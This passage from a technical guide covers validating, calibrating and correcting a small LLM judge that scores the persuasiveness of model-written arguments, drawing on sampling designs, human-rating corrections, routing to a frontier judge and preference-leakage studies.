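where a_d is a judge's agreement with the human labels on the disputed answers and a_s is its agreement on the others. DeepSeek matched the human label on about 60% of the disputed answers and 91.4% overall, which implies about 94% on the rest. Without the weights, its overall figure would have been about 77%. Claude's weighted figure was 90.0%.

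The design helps mainly with comparing judges. Any difference between two judges' agreement with people comes from the answers on which the judges disagree, and a random sample of 504 answers would have contained only about 42 of those. On these figures, the difference of 1.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.0, compared with about 2.5 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would have been about as precise for estimating how good one judge is.

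The sample of agreements is still essential because mistakes that both judges make can show up only there. The study's main weakness is that one person did all the labelling, so it has no measure of agreement between humans. It also found that DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected. Using Claude instead raised the models' scores by 4 to 15 points but didn't reverse any of the significant differences.

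To use this design for persuasiveness, the researcher can define a disagreement as a gap of at least two points between the small judge and the frontier judge. If the judges disagree on 8% of 3,000 new arguments, 240 are disputed. Three ratings each for 200 of these and 200 others would cost $600. The original 400 should remain a separate random sample so that the main result needs no weights.

### Checks by writer, topic, stance and length

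The researcher should calculate the mean difference between the small judge's scores and the frontier judge's scores separately for each writer. The 400 arguments alone are too few for this check. With 40 arguments per writer and errors of 0.6 points, chance would produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the writers an unbiased judge seems to favour most and least, because ten writers are being compared. Another 3,000 frontier scores for randomly chosen new arguments would cost about $101 and reduce this gap to about 0.1 points.

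The same check against human ratings costs far more. If the differences between the judge's scores and the human ratings have a standard deviation of two points, measuring the shift between two writers to within 0.4 points takes about 190 rated arguments from each. Ten writers would require about 1,900 arguments, which would cost about $2,850 to rate.

To check agreement by topic, the researcher can group the 200 claims into about ten areas, such as transport and health, since most single topics have too few held-out arguments. To check it by stance, the researcher can compare arguments for and against the same claims. A judge that consistently scores one side higher than people do may be biased toward that side, which would distort the ranking if some writers argue that side better than others.

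Correlations are misleading in these subgroups because they fall when the scores cover a narrower range. A judge with a correlation of 0.90 on scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 would drop to 0.72 on a group with a standard deviation of 0.75, even if its errors were the same size. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual writing, warns against reading agreement within narrow bands of quality for this reason. Mean differences and mean absolute errors don't have this problem.

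Length needs a different check. The partial correlation estimates how well two sets of scores agree among arguments of similar length:

r_xy·l = (r_xy − r_xl r_yl) / √[(1 − r_xl²)(1 − r_yl²)].

Suppose the small judge's scores correlate with people's ratings at 0.5 and with length at 0.6, and people's ratings correlate with length at 0.4. The partial correlation between the judge and people, controlling for length, is 0.26 / 0.73 = 0.35, so a good part of the apparent agreement may come from a shared preference for longer arguments. Some of that preference may be justified, but a judge whose partial correlation is near zero predicts people's ratings little better than word count does.

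### Reading the largest disagreements

Agreement statistics show where judges and people disagree, but rarely why. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared seventeen small open-weight judges with people on 1,600 news summaries. The two groups' quality estimates correlated at 0.37, but the ratings that were hard to predict from each group's overall pattern overlapped much less (0.15). The judges' ratings were most erratic on faithfulness to the source, while people's were most erratic on coherence.

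The researcher can look for similar patterns by reading about 60 arguments: the 20 that the small judge overrates most compared with people, the 20 it underrates most, and 20 on which they agree. Someone else should first shuffle the arguments and remove the scores and the writers' names, because a researcher who knows the groups can too easily find a reason for every disagreement. The researcher then scores each argument and notes anything unusual, such as invented statistics, sarcasm or a concession to the other side, before seeing which group it came from.

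Some of these arguments will be included only because their three human ratings were, by chance, unusually high or low. If the blind reader's scores are closer to the small judge's on many of them, that is the likely explanation, and new human ratings of the same arguments would move closer to the judge's scores. A pattern such as "the judge overrates arguments with invented statistics" is worth testing on fresh arguments before anyone changes the training data.

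### Setting pass marks in advance

The researcher should write down the pass marks before opening the human ratings, because it is tempting to decide that results are good enough after seeing them. The pass marks should be based on the decision that the scores will inform.

A pass threshold from another task can be impossible to reach. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, which 36 of 54 judges achieved. It then compared each judge's kappa with the kappa between people, and 27 judges passed. The 0.80 threshold was reasonable there because people agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.80. For persuasiveness ratings with a limit of 0.76, even a perfect judge would be expected to fail the first step. The comparison with people transfers better to other tasks. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also used this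 kind of comparison, checking each judge's kappa against the range of the ten kappas between pairs of its five experts.

Different decisions also need different measures of agreement. When ranking writers, errors on single arguments mostly average out, so consistent overrating or underrating of particular writers matters most. When picking out the strongest arguments, agreement on single texts is crucial. With a correlation of 0.6, the judge's top 1% would average only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in people's ratings, compared with 2.7 for the true top 1%. When filtering out harmful attempts to persuade, the share of attempts that the judge misses needs to be limited.

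The form below is filled in for the example project. The researcher is deciding how to rank the ten writers by average judged strength, and will not report a gap of less than 0.3 points between two writers. The thresholds are judgement calls, and another project would need its own.

| Check | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People with people | Alpha of at least 0.2 | Clarify the instructions or add raters |
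| Frontier judge with people | At least as close to two raters' average as the third rater is, and clearly better than length or a constant score | Change the prompt or train on human ratings |
| Small judge with frontier judge | Correlation of at least 0.85 at the lower end of the interval | Add training scores or change the design |
| Small judge with people | Correlation no more than 0.10 below the frontier judge's, at the worse end of the interval for the difference | Read the disagreements, then retrain |
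| Shifts between writers | Largest gap of 0.15 points on 3,400 arguments | Correct the averages before ranking |
| Topic areas and stance | No group's mean difference more than 0.3 points from the overall one | Report the groups separately |
| Missing scores | No more than 2% for any writer | Repair the prompt and score all ten again |

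## Calibrating the scores and correcting averages

A judge can put arguments in the right order and still give them the wrong numbers. Suppose the small judge in the example project uses too little of the scale, so that the frontier judge's score averages 1.5 times the small judge's score minus 2.5:

| Small judge's score | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average frontier score | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Applying this formula to every score doesn't change the order of the arguments, so the rank correlation with any reference stays the same. But the correction matters when comparing averages or setting a cut-off. Two writers whose raw scores average 5 and 6 are 1.5 points apart on the frontier judge's scale, and a search for arguments with raw scores of at least 8 would miss those the small judge scores 7.5.

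### Linear, isotonic and quantile adjustment

To calibrate the judge, the researcher takes texts that have both a small-judge score s and a reference score y, and fits a function g that turns s into an adjusted score.

A linear adjustment is a straight line, g(s) = α + βs. Least squares gives

β = Σ (s − s̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (s − s̄)², α = ȳ − βs̄.

The line needs little data because it has only two numbers to estimate. If the two judges correlate at 0.9 and the frontier scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, then 100 texts are enough to estimate the line to within about 0.13 points in the middle of the scale and 0.29 points at two standard deviations from it. The line can produce scores outside the scale. Here a raw 1 becomes −1 and a raw 9 becomes 11, so the researcher has to cut the results off at 0 and 9.

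Isotonic regression picks the function with the smallest squared error among those that never give a higher raw score a lower adjusted score. The algorithm sorts the texts by raw score and averages neighbours whose reference scores are in the wrong order. If four sorted texts have reference scores of 2, 4, 3 and 6, their adjusted scores are 2, 3.5, 3.5 and 6. This method can follow a bend in the relationship between raw and reference scores, but it creates ties and needs far more data at the ends of the scale. The average for the top 1% of 3,000 texts, which is 30 texts, is accurate to about 0.23 points, compared with 0.64 for the four texts in the top 1% of 400.

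Quantile matching gives each raw score the reference score at the same percentile:

g(s) = F_y⁻¹(F_s(s)),

where F_s and F_y are the shares of small-judge and reference scores at or below a given value. If 10% of the small judge's scores are 3.8 or lower and 10% of the frontier scores are 3.1 or lower, a 3.8 becomes a 3.1. It needs about as much data at the ends as isotonic regression does. It also ignores which scores belong to the same text, so it can give even a judge that scores at random a perfect-looking distribution.

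Fitting any of these adjustments requires texts from outside the training set. The researcher can use the 3,000 extra frontier scores bought to check for shifts between writers, fitting all three adjustments on 2,000 texts and comparing them on the other 1,000.

With a few hundred labels, a line is the safer choice. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, found a similar pattern when combining the verdicts of up to seven judges. Simple formulas had a lower error than a table with a separate entry for every combination of verdicts in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 11 of those 16. The table had a lower error in a constructed case where the judges' verdicts interacted strongly and there were enough labels to fill its entries.

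### Frontier scores or human ratings as the reference

Adjusting the small judge's scores to match frontier scores puts them on the frontier judge's scale, including any harshness or leniency in that judge's scoring. Adjusting to human ratings avoids this, but human ratings are noisier, so fitting a line to them with the same accuracy takes about six times as many texts in this example.

The choice of method matters more with human ratings. Suppose the small judge's scores, after adjustment to the frontier scale, average 5.4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while the human ratings average 5.1 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and the two correlate at 0.615. Least squares then gives a slope of 0.82 and turns an 8 into a 7.2, the average human rating of arguments that the judge scores at 8. Quantile matching turns the same 8 into about 8.6.

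The higher figure comes from stretching the judge's scores until they are as spread out as the human ratings, although some of that spread is disagreement between raters. If the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.57, as assumed earlier, the human ratings would have a standard deviation of 1.5 without noise, the same as the judge's scores. Quantile matching is therefore useful for reproducing the distribution of ratings, and least squares for predicting the rating of a particular argument.

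For the example project, a line fitted to the frontier scores is enough for calibration, and the researcher can save the 400 human ratings for correcting averages. Using the same ratings for both calibration and correction would make the judge's remaining errors look smaller than they are, especially with a flexible adjustment.

### How calibration changed eight judges

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) calibrated judges against human ratings on five collections of texts, all scored from 1 to 5, and tested the results on a held-out 30% of the texts. The table shows median results for the three methods described above. The first row is derived from the percentage improvements the paper reports. The third column gives the average distance, in points, that the judge's scores would have to move for their distribution to match the human one.

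| Adjustment | Mean absolute error | Distance between distributions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Linear | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

All three methods reduced the error by a quarter or more, but only quantile matching brought the distributions closer together. The small differences in error are not a good reason to choose one method over another. The linear and quantile figures seem to be the best results reached as labels arrived one at a time, while isotonic regression was fitted only once. Calibration left the median Spearman correlation with people unchanged at 0.494.

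Subasic and colleagues also measured how much more error six smaller judges had than two large ones, GPT-5 and Kimi K3, averaged over all the calibration methods they tried.

| Judge | Gap to GPT-5, before | After | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 0.023 | 84% |
| Qwen3-30B | – | 0.072 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | – | – | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.570 | 0.324 | 43% |
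| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.082 | 0.197 | gap grew by 140% |

The pattern was similar for Kimi K3, where calibration closed 64% to 69% of the gap for the two medium-sized judges and 41% to 46% for the three small ones that improved. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to both large judges and ended up further from both. Up to 20% of its replies could not be parsed, compared with less than 3% for every other judge, so the problem may be the parser and not the calibration. Calibration doesn't change how a judge ranks texts, so a smaller gap in error doesn't mean that a small judge has become as good as a large one at telling strong texts from weak ones.

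Most of the benefit came from the first labels. After 200 labels, the error was typically 5% to 6% above the lowest that the same run reached, and after 100 it was about 9% above. Among methods fitted in one go, ten times as much data reduced the error by only 4.3%. On the BiGGen Bench collection, no method reached the standard that nearly all of them met elsewhere. Each of its questions has its own scoring criteria, so a single adjustment has to average over different relationships between the judge's scores and the labels. The example project asks one question about every argument, which makes it a better candidate for a single adjustment.

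### When adjustment makes scores worse

An adjustment that is right on average can enlarge the errors that matter most. Suppose the small judge's raw scores wrongly put writer B 0.2 points ahead of writer A. Multiplying every score by 1.5 widens that gap to 0.3 points, the smallest difference between writers that the project would report.

Removing a suspected bias carries a different risk, because the feature behind it may be a real sign of quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a method that removes the effect of length from a judge's preferences. On a collection of news summaries, length correlated with human scores at 0.79, and removing its effect lowered the share of the best summaries the judge identified from 0.52 to 0.43. That result rests on 20 articles, but the share also fell on a set of chatbot answers, from 0.58 to 0.52.

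The safeguard is to compare raw and adjusted scores separately for each writer, using labelled texts left out of the fitting, and to keep the raw scores if the adjustment doesn't help.

### Correcting an average with human ratings

Even after calibration to the frontier judge, the small judge's average may differ from the one people would give. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to correct this without knowing why the judge errs. The corrected average is

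(1/N) Σ f(all texts) − (1/n) Σ [f(rated texts) − y],

where f is the judge's score, y is the human rating, N is the number of texts in the bulk run and n is the number that people rated. Its 95% interval is

± 1.96 √(σ_d²/n + σ_f²/N),

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences between judge and people, and σ_f that of the judge's scores.

In the example, the small judge's average over all 100,000 arguments is 5.40. On the 400 human-rated arguments, people score 0.30 lower than the judge on average, so the corrected average is 5.10. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.6, which gives a margin of 1.96 × 1.6 / √400 = 0.16. The judge's 100,000 scores add almost no uncertainty because there are so many of them. Averaging the 400 human ratings alone, which have a standard deviation of 2.0, would give a margin of 0.20.

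To reach 0.16 with human ratings alone, the researcher would need 400 × (2.0/1.6)² = 625 rated arguments. The judge saves 225 of them, or about $338. Training the judge cost far more than that, so a researcher who wants only one overall average should pay for more human ratings instead.

The 400 arguments that people rate must be a random sample of the bulk run. Suppose the judge overrates long arguments by 0.6 points and scores short ones correctly. If half of the arguments are long, its average is 0.30 too high. If people rate only short arguments because they take less time, the measured difference between the judge and people is zero, and the "corrected" average stays at 5.40, with a narrow interval that excludes the true 5.10. Choosing the most interesting arguments, or those on which the two judges disagree, causes the same problem unless the researcher weights the ratings, as in the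 study of disputed answers described earlier.

The judge must also be independent of the ratings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even glancing at the disagreements and adjusting the prompt makes the judge's errors look smaller on those texts than elsewhere. If the researcher retrains the small judge because it failed its test against the 400, the correction needs new ratings.

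A weak judge can make this estimate worse than one from human ratings alone, which happens here if its correlation with the human ratings is below 0.375, given the assumed standard deviations. A later version of the method weights the judge's scores between 0 and 1 by how well they predict the human ratings. With enough ratings, its estimate is no worse than one from human ratings alone. In the example, the weight is about 0.82 and the margin falls only from 0.157 to 0.155.

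For a judge that answers yes or no, there is another option. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the share of texts the judge labels yes, q₁ is the share of true yeses it recognises and q₀ the share of true noes. If q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7 and 20% of the texts really attempt to persuade, the judge will report 42%, and the formula turns this back into 20%. It stays accurate when the human-labelled sample contains a different share of yeses from the bulk run, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both. The interval has to include the uncertainty in those error rates, which a huge bulk run does nothing to reduce.

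### How much human rating a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. They consider texts whose true score is either 0 or 1, a random sample with true labels, and any number of further texts that have only the judge's verdict. No method that is right on average, without modelling the individual texts, can make the labels worth more than

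1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores.

They then show that this factor is at most two if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 80 of the 100 answers correctly. If all the judge's mistakes are correct answers marked wrong, ρ² is 0.375 and each true label is worth 1.6 labels used without the judge. If all its mistakes are wrong answers marked correct, the judge has approved every answer and saves no labels. Agreement is 80% in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how many labels the judge saves.

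In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, yes-or-no verdicts achieved a factor above two only when top models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit of two to judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. The limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than the task itself, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Cleverer sampling may also slightly exceed it.

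The proof of the factor of two doesn't apply to the example project, because its ratings run from 0 to 9. The formula 1/(1 − ρ²) still describes how much prediction-powered inference can gain, and a correlation of 0.615 gives a factor of 1.6. If the human ratings have the assumed reliability of 0.57, even a perfect judge would make each rated argument only as informative as 2.3 rated arguments without a judge.

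Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, where a set of labels was as informative as one about 1.5 times its size, and abandoning the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. The example's judge has a ρ² of 0.38, just short of the target.

### Correcting each writer's average

The project's main purpose is to compare writers, and applying the same correction of 0.30 to all of them can't change their ranking. Dorner and colleagues show how badly a ranking can go wrong without separate corrections. In their example, models answer yes-or-no questions, and a judge model's answers serve as the key. If every evaluated model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong, the judge ranks the models in reverse order of accuracy, because it marks correct answers that differ from its own as mistakes.

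High agreement with human ratings doesn't prevent a judge's uncorrected scores from leading to wrong conclusions. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected ratings were most likely to give false positives when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a judge with little random error makes even a small bias statistically significant. In a constructed example, a judge that favored longer texts gave two versions of a feedback tool nearly the same average score (a difference of −0.08 points out of 25), although the version with shorter texts was 1.5 points better. The judge's agreement with people still looked excellent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83. Fifteen human ratings per version were enough to correct the difference to 1.43, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

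Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each group being compared. The project has 40 per writer, but the margin of error is still 0.50 points on each corrected average and 0.70 on the difference between two writers. Reducing the margin on the difference to 0.3 would take about $3,300 worth of human ratings.

Correcting towards the frontier judge takes far fewer scored arguments, because the two judges' scores differ by much less. With 340 frontier-scored arguments per writer outside the training set and differences of 0.6 points, the margin on each average is 0.06. In the earlier example, the small judge gave writers A and B averages of 5.5 and 5.7. The correction would restore the frontier judge's averages of 5.8 and 5.6, which rank A above B. Any favouritism in the frontier judge's scores would remain.

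*SLMEval* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) gives each writer model a weight based on a small number of human preferences, then multiplies a small judge's scores by that weight. On two kinds of message from a to-do-list app, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.48 and 0.57, higher than those of any other automatic method tested. But the weights already reflect people's opinions of the same models, so it is unclear how much the judge's scores contributed.

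### Sending uncertain texts to the frontier judge

The researcher can also have the small judge score every text and send only those it scores with low confidence to the frontier judge. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) proposed a chain of judges that works this way, with confidence thresholds that guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people.

For a judge that gives a probability to each digit, the standard deviation of that distribution is a simple measure of uncertainty. In the earlier examples, it is 1.8 for the argument with probability on 3, 7 and 8, and 0.6 for the one with probability on 6, 7 and 8. A threshold of 1.2 would send only the first to the frontier judge. If 10% of the arguments exceed the threshold, the frontier calls cost $336 instead of $3,360. But the small judge learned from repeated frontier replies that varied by 0.9 points, so some spread is normal even when its expected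 score is right.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of scoring students' work, gives two conditions for this to help. The small judge must agree with people less on the texts it sends on than on those it keeps, and the large judge must do better on the texts it receives. In all three model families tested, the small model's kappa was 0.37 to 0.62 lower on the decisions it sent on. The Claude pair came close to the large model's accuracy while sending on only 7% of decisions. The Gemini pair cut costs by 81% but didn't match the large model's accuracy, because the small model's confidence didn't predict its errors well.

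To set the threshold, the researcher takes labelled arguments from the project that both judges have scored and calculates the error and cost that each of a range of thresholds would have produced. The labels should be human ratings, because if the frontier judge's scores were used as labels, every text sent to it would show zero error. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses this procedure and notes that, with about 100 labels, a cautious rule accepts a threshold only if the two judges together perform almost as well as the stronger judge alone.

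Choosing the threshold for sending items to a stronger judge is risky with a small sample. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a threshold chosen on 78 items sent on 16% of the test items and left accuracy 17 points short, because the 78 happened to be easier. Thresholds borrowed from other benchmarks sent on between 33% and 100%. With a better small judge, the method matched Claude Opus's 91.7% accuracy on one benchmark at 21% of its cost. A weak small judge saves little. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the chosen thresholds sent 92% to 100% of items to the stronger judge.

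No threshold catches an error the judge is confident about. Suppose an argument contains an invented statistic and the small judge gives a score of 8 a probability of 0.95. The spread is tiny, so the argument isn't sent to a larger model, even if people would give it a 3. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) found many such errors on a hard reasoning test in several languages. Among the fifth of answers the small models were most confident about, 63% to 86% were wrong. Sending those answers to the large models would have helped little, because the large models corrected only 16% to 22% of the errors. The researcher should have people check a random sample of confident scores too.

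Mixing judges can also distort averages. If the frontier judge scores half a point higher than the small judge, and 20% of writer A's arguments go to it but only 5% of writer B's, A's average gains 0.075 points on B's from the routing alone. Calibrating the small judge first reduces this distortion, and the 400 human-rated arguments must go through the same routing before anyone uses them to correct an average. For ranking the ten writers, the random frontier sample is a better use of the money. Sending uncertain texts to the frontier judge is more useful for finding the strongest arguments or filtering out harmful ones, where individual scores matter.

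### What to report with bulk scores

Arawjo's checklist for publishing such results covers the judge, the human sample, how well they agree, and the correction. The table completes the checklist for the example project and adds entries for the adjustment, missing scores and routing.

| Item | Example project |
|---|---|
| Property and scale | Judged strength, 0 to 9, with the full prompt |
| Judge | Qwen3.5 9B, with the versions of the model and adapter; expected score from one call |
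| Training | 3,000 frontier scores, with the frontier model's dated version |
| Adjustment | 1.5 × score − 2.5, cut off at 0 and 9, fitted to 3,000 other frontier scores |
| Human sample | 400 arguments drawn at random and kept out of training, selection and fitting |
| Raters | Three per argument, averaged; how they were recruited, and their alpha |
| Agreement with people | Correlation of 0.615 (ρ² = 0.38), and the figure for each writer |
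| Overall average | 5.40 before correction, 5.10 ± 0.16 after; equivalent to 625 human-rated arguments |
| Writers' averages | Raw and corrected, with intervals, and whether the correction used frontier scores or human ratings |
| Missing scores | Share for each writer, by cause |
| Routing | None; otherwise the threshold and the share of each writer's arguments sent on |

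## New writers, new topics and optimisation against the judge

A small judge that meets every pass mark has done so only for ten writers, 200 topics and arguments of one typical length. Its parameters stay the same afterwards, but the texts it reads and how people use its scores may change.

### Newer and stronger writers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how trained judges age. They divided nine open-weight models into a weaker, mostly older group, whose models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a stronger, mostly newer group, whose models solved 42% to 50%. Each judge was trained on about 70,000 pairs of answers from one group. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer by the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one whichever came first. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged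 correctly on new problems, for the training method that usually did best.

| Judge | Trained on | Tested on older writers | Tested on newer writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | nothing | 30.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | older writers | 58.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | newer writers | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | nothing | 33.8 | 29.1 |
| Ministral-8B | older writers | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| Ministral-8B | newer writers | 58.8 | 60.9 |
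| Mistral-24B | nothing | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| Mistral-24B | older writers | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-24B | newer writers | 68.5 | 71.1 |

With all three training methods, judges trained on older writers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. But the untrained judges also did about 3 to 5 points worse on the newer writers, so much of the drop comes from the newer answers being harder to judge. The gain from retraining is a better measure of how much a judge has aged, because it compares two judges on the same answers. It ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points. The retrained judges lost at most 3.3 points on the older writers and sometimes improved. On multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points.

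Singh and colleagues also took judges trained on older writers and trained them further on newer ones. On newer writers, this raised Llama's accuracy from 33.9% to 37.2% and hardly changed that of the other two judges. All three remained about four points below the judges trained from scratch. These results suggest that further training doesn't remove most of the advantage of retraining from scratch, although Singh and colleagues conclude that it does. At $22 a run, the example project can afford to start again from the original Qwen model, using the old and new scores together.

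These tasks had right answers, so the results may not carry over to persuasiveness. A judge that gives scores may also pull a strong new writer towards the average, as Pauli and colleagues' scorer did with extreme scores. Suppose the training arguments average 5, the small judge's scores correlate at 0.9 with the frontier judge's, and the frontier judge gives an eleventh writer an average of 7.5. If the small judge detects the new writer's strengths no better than differences among the old writers, its scores will reflect only 0.9² = 81% of the 2.5-point lead, and the writer will average about 7.0. An adjustment fitted to the old writers won't fix this, because the judge's scores for them are already right on average.

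The researcher should also treat each new version of a model as a new writer, because versions with the same name can differ in persuasiveness and accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), models argued about politics with people in the UK, who gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

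### New topics

Judges can also overfit to the questions in their training data. Singh and colleagues tested each judge on new answers to problems from its training set and on answers to new problems. Accuracy was lower on the new problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. The untrained judges did almost equally well on both sets, so the gap comes from training. The example project has a similar split, with 150 topics in its training set and 50 outside it. A later project on advertising or health advice would differ even more from the training topics. A scorer can still do well on unfamiliar material, as the persuasive-style scorer by Pauli and colleagues did on sources left out of its training.

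An adjustment to the scores may transfer worse than the judge does. In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab published an audit of 1,176 transfers, each of which took an adjustment fitted in one domain and applied it in another, such as from mathematics to summaries. Thirteen judges stated the probability s that an answer was correct. The two main adjustments were temperature scaling,

g(s) = σ(ln[s/(1 − s)] / T),

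and Platt scaling,

g(s) = σ(a · ln[s/(1 − s)] + b),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Temperature scaling makes every probability more or less extreme, while Platt scaling can also shift them all up or down. Afrin and Shihab measured error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The table covers the 448 transfers in the main experiment, where the unadjusted error averaged 0.414.

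| Adjustment | Fitted on | Average change in error | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | all other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

The 34% and 9% contrasted in the paper's abstract come from different kinds of adjustment. For temperature scaling alone, local labels lowered the share made worse only from 13% to 9%, and the uncertainty is large. More importantly, Platt scaling, the more flexible adjustment, transferred badly. It did even worse with four newer judges of seven to nine billion parameters, which started with better probabilities. Using Platt scaling from another domain increased their error in 55% of transfers.

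Afrin and Shihab found no easy way to tell when Platt scaling would fail to transfer to a new domain. The difference in accuracy between two domains correlated at only 0.25 with the change in error after scaling, and at 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. A formal test for failed transfers detected 13% of them even with 1,024 labels per domain. They recommend using labels from the new domain to refit the scaling instead.

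Sixteen labels may be too few for persuasiveness. If the small judge's scores typically differ from the frontier judge's by 0.6 points, 16 frontier scores estimate an average shift to within 0.3 points, and 100 estimate it to within 0.12.

### Longer texts and conversations

A bias that is hard to notice on short arguments can become large on long ones. Suppose the small judge adds 0.2 points per 100 words more than the frontier judge would. If the training arguments are all about 250 words long, this hardly affects how their scores compare, but a 600-word speech gains 0.7 points relative to them.

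The researcher should treat conversations as a new task with its own prompt, training scores and human ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations averaging seven turns moved opinions further than a 200-word message by the same model, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. Scoring each message separately would miss whatever the exchange adds, such as an answer to the person's own objection. But a judge that reads the whole conversation may score the person's stated reaction instead of the argument, as the one in *Ψ-Bench* did.

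### A changed frontier judge

If the frontier judge has been replaced by a new version when the researcher buys more scores to check the small judge or train it further, a disagreement may come from that change. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had to use Gemini 2.0 for a later experiment because Gemini 1.5, one of their judges, became unavailable during the study.

The researcher can fix this by having the new version rescore the 3,000 training arguments, which costs about $101. If it shifts every writer's average by the same amount, the researcher can subtract the difference. If it favours some writers more than the old version did, the two sets of scores shouldn't be compared, but the researcher can train a replacement judge on the new set.

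### Judges that favour their relatives

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models trained on answers from the judge itself or from a related model. To test for it, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the trained copies against each other.

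For two judges A and B, each with its own student, the leakage score is

½ [(W_AA − M_A)/M_A + (W_BB − M_B)/M_B].

W_AA is the share of comparisons that A's student wins when A is the judge, and M_A is the average of that student's win shares under judges A and B. W_BB and M_B are the corresponding values for B's student. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own judge and 40% under the other, the score is 20%.

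The next table shows how the score depended on the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training answers. The students were copies of Mistral-7B, and the judges came from the GPT and Gemini families.

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The answering model had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
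| Same family, earlier generation | 2.8% |

The effect varied between pairs of judges. The score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, but at least 16% for every pair that included Gemini. The test measures only how far two judges disagree, so it doesn't show which of them is further from people's opinions. Bias was generally stronger on subjective questions, which is a concern for scoring persuasiveness.

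Much of the preference seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of three students had written an answer. In one experiment, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Rewriting is a poor remedy when judging persuasiveness, though, because style can help make an argument strong.

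Suppose the frontier judge in the example is a Claude model, and three of the ten writers are Claude models or learned from Claude's answers. A small judge that copies the frontier judge accurately will presumably also copy its favouritism towards those three writers, though Li and colleagues did not test a judge trained on another judge's scores. The small judge started as a Qwen model, so its scores for any Qwen writers also need to be checked for favouritism.

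The researcher can compare the average difference between the judge's scores and people's for related and unrelated writers. With 120 related arguments among the 400, and differences that typically vary by 1.6 points, this comparison can detect only a bias of about 0.34 points or more. Using scores from another company's frontier judge instead of people's can detect a smaller bias. If the two judges' scores typically differ by one point, 1,000 arguments are enough to detect a bias of about 0.14 points, at a cost of roughly $34.

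### Using the judge to choose or train texts

Until now the judge has only measured arguments. A researcher can also have a model write several arguments and keep the highest-scoring one, or train that model to earn higher scores. Both uses favour arguments that the judge overrates.

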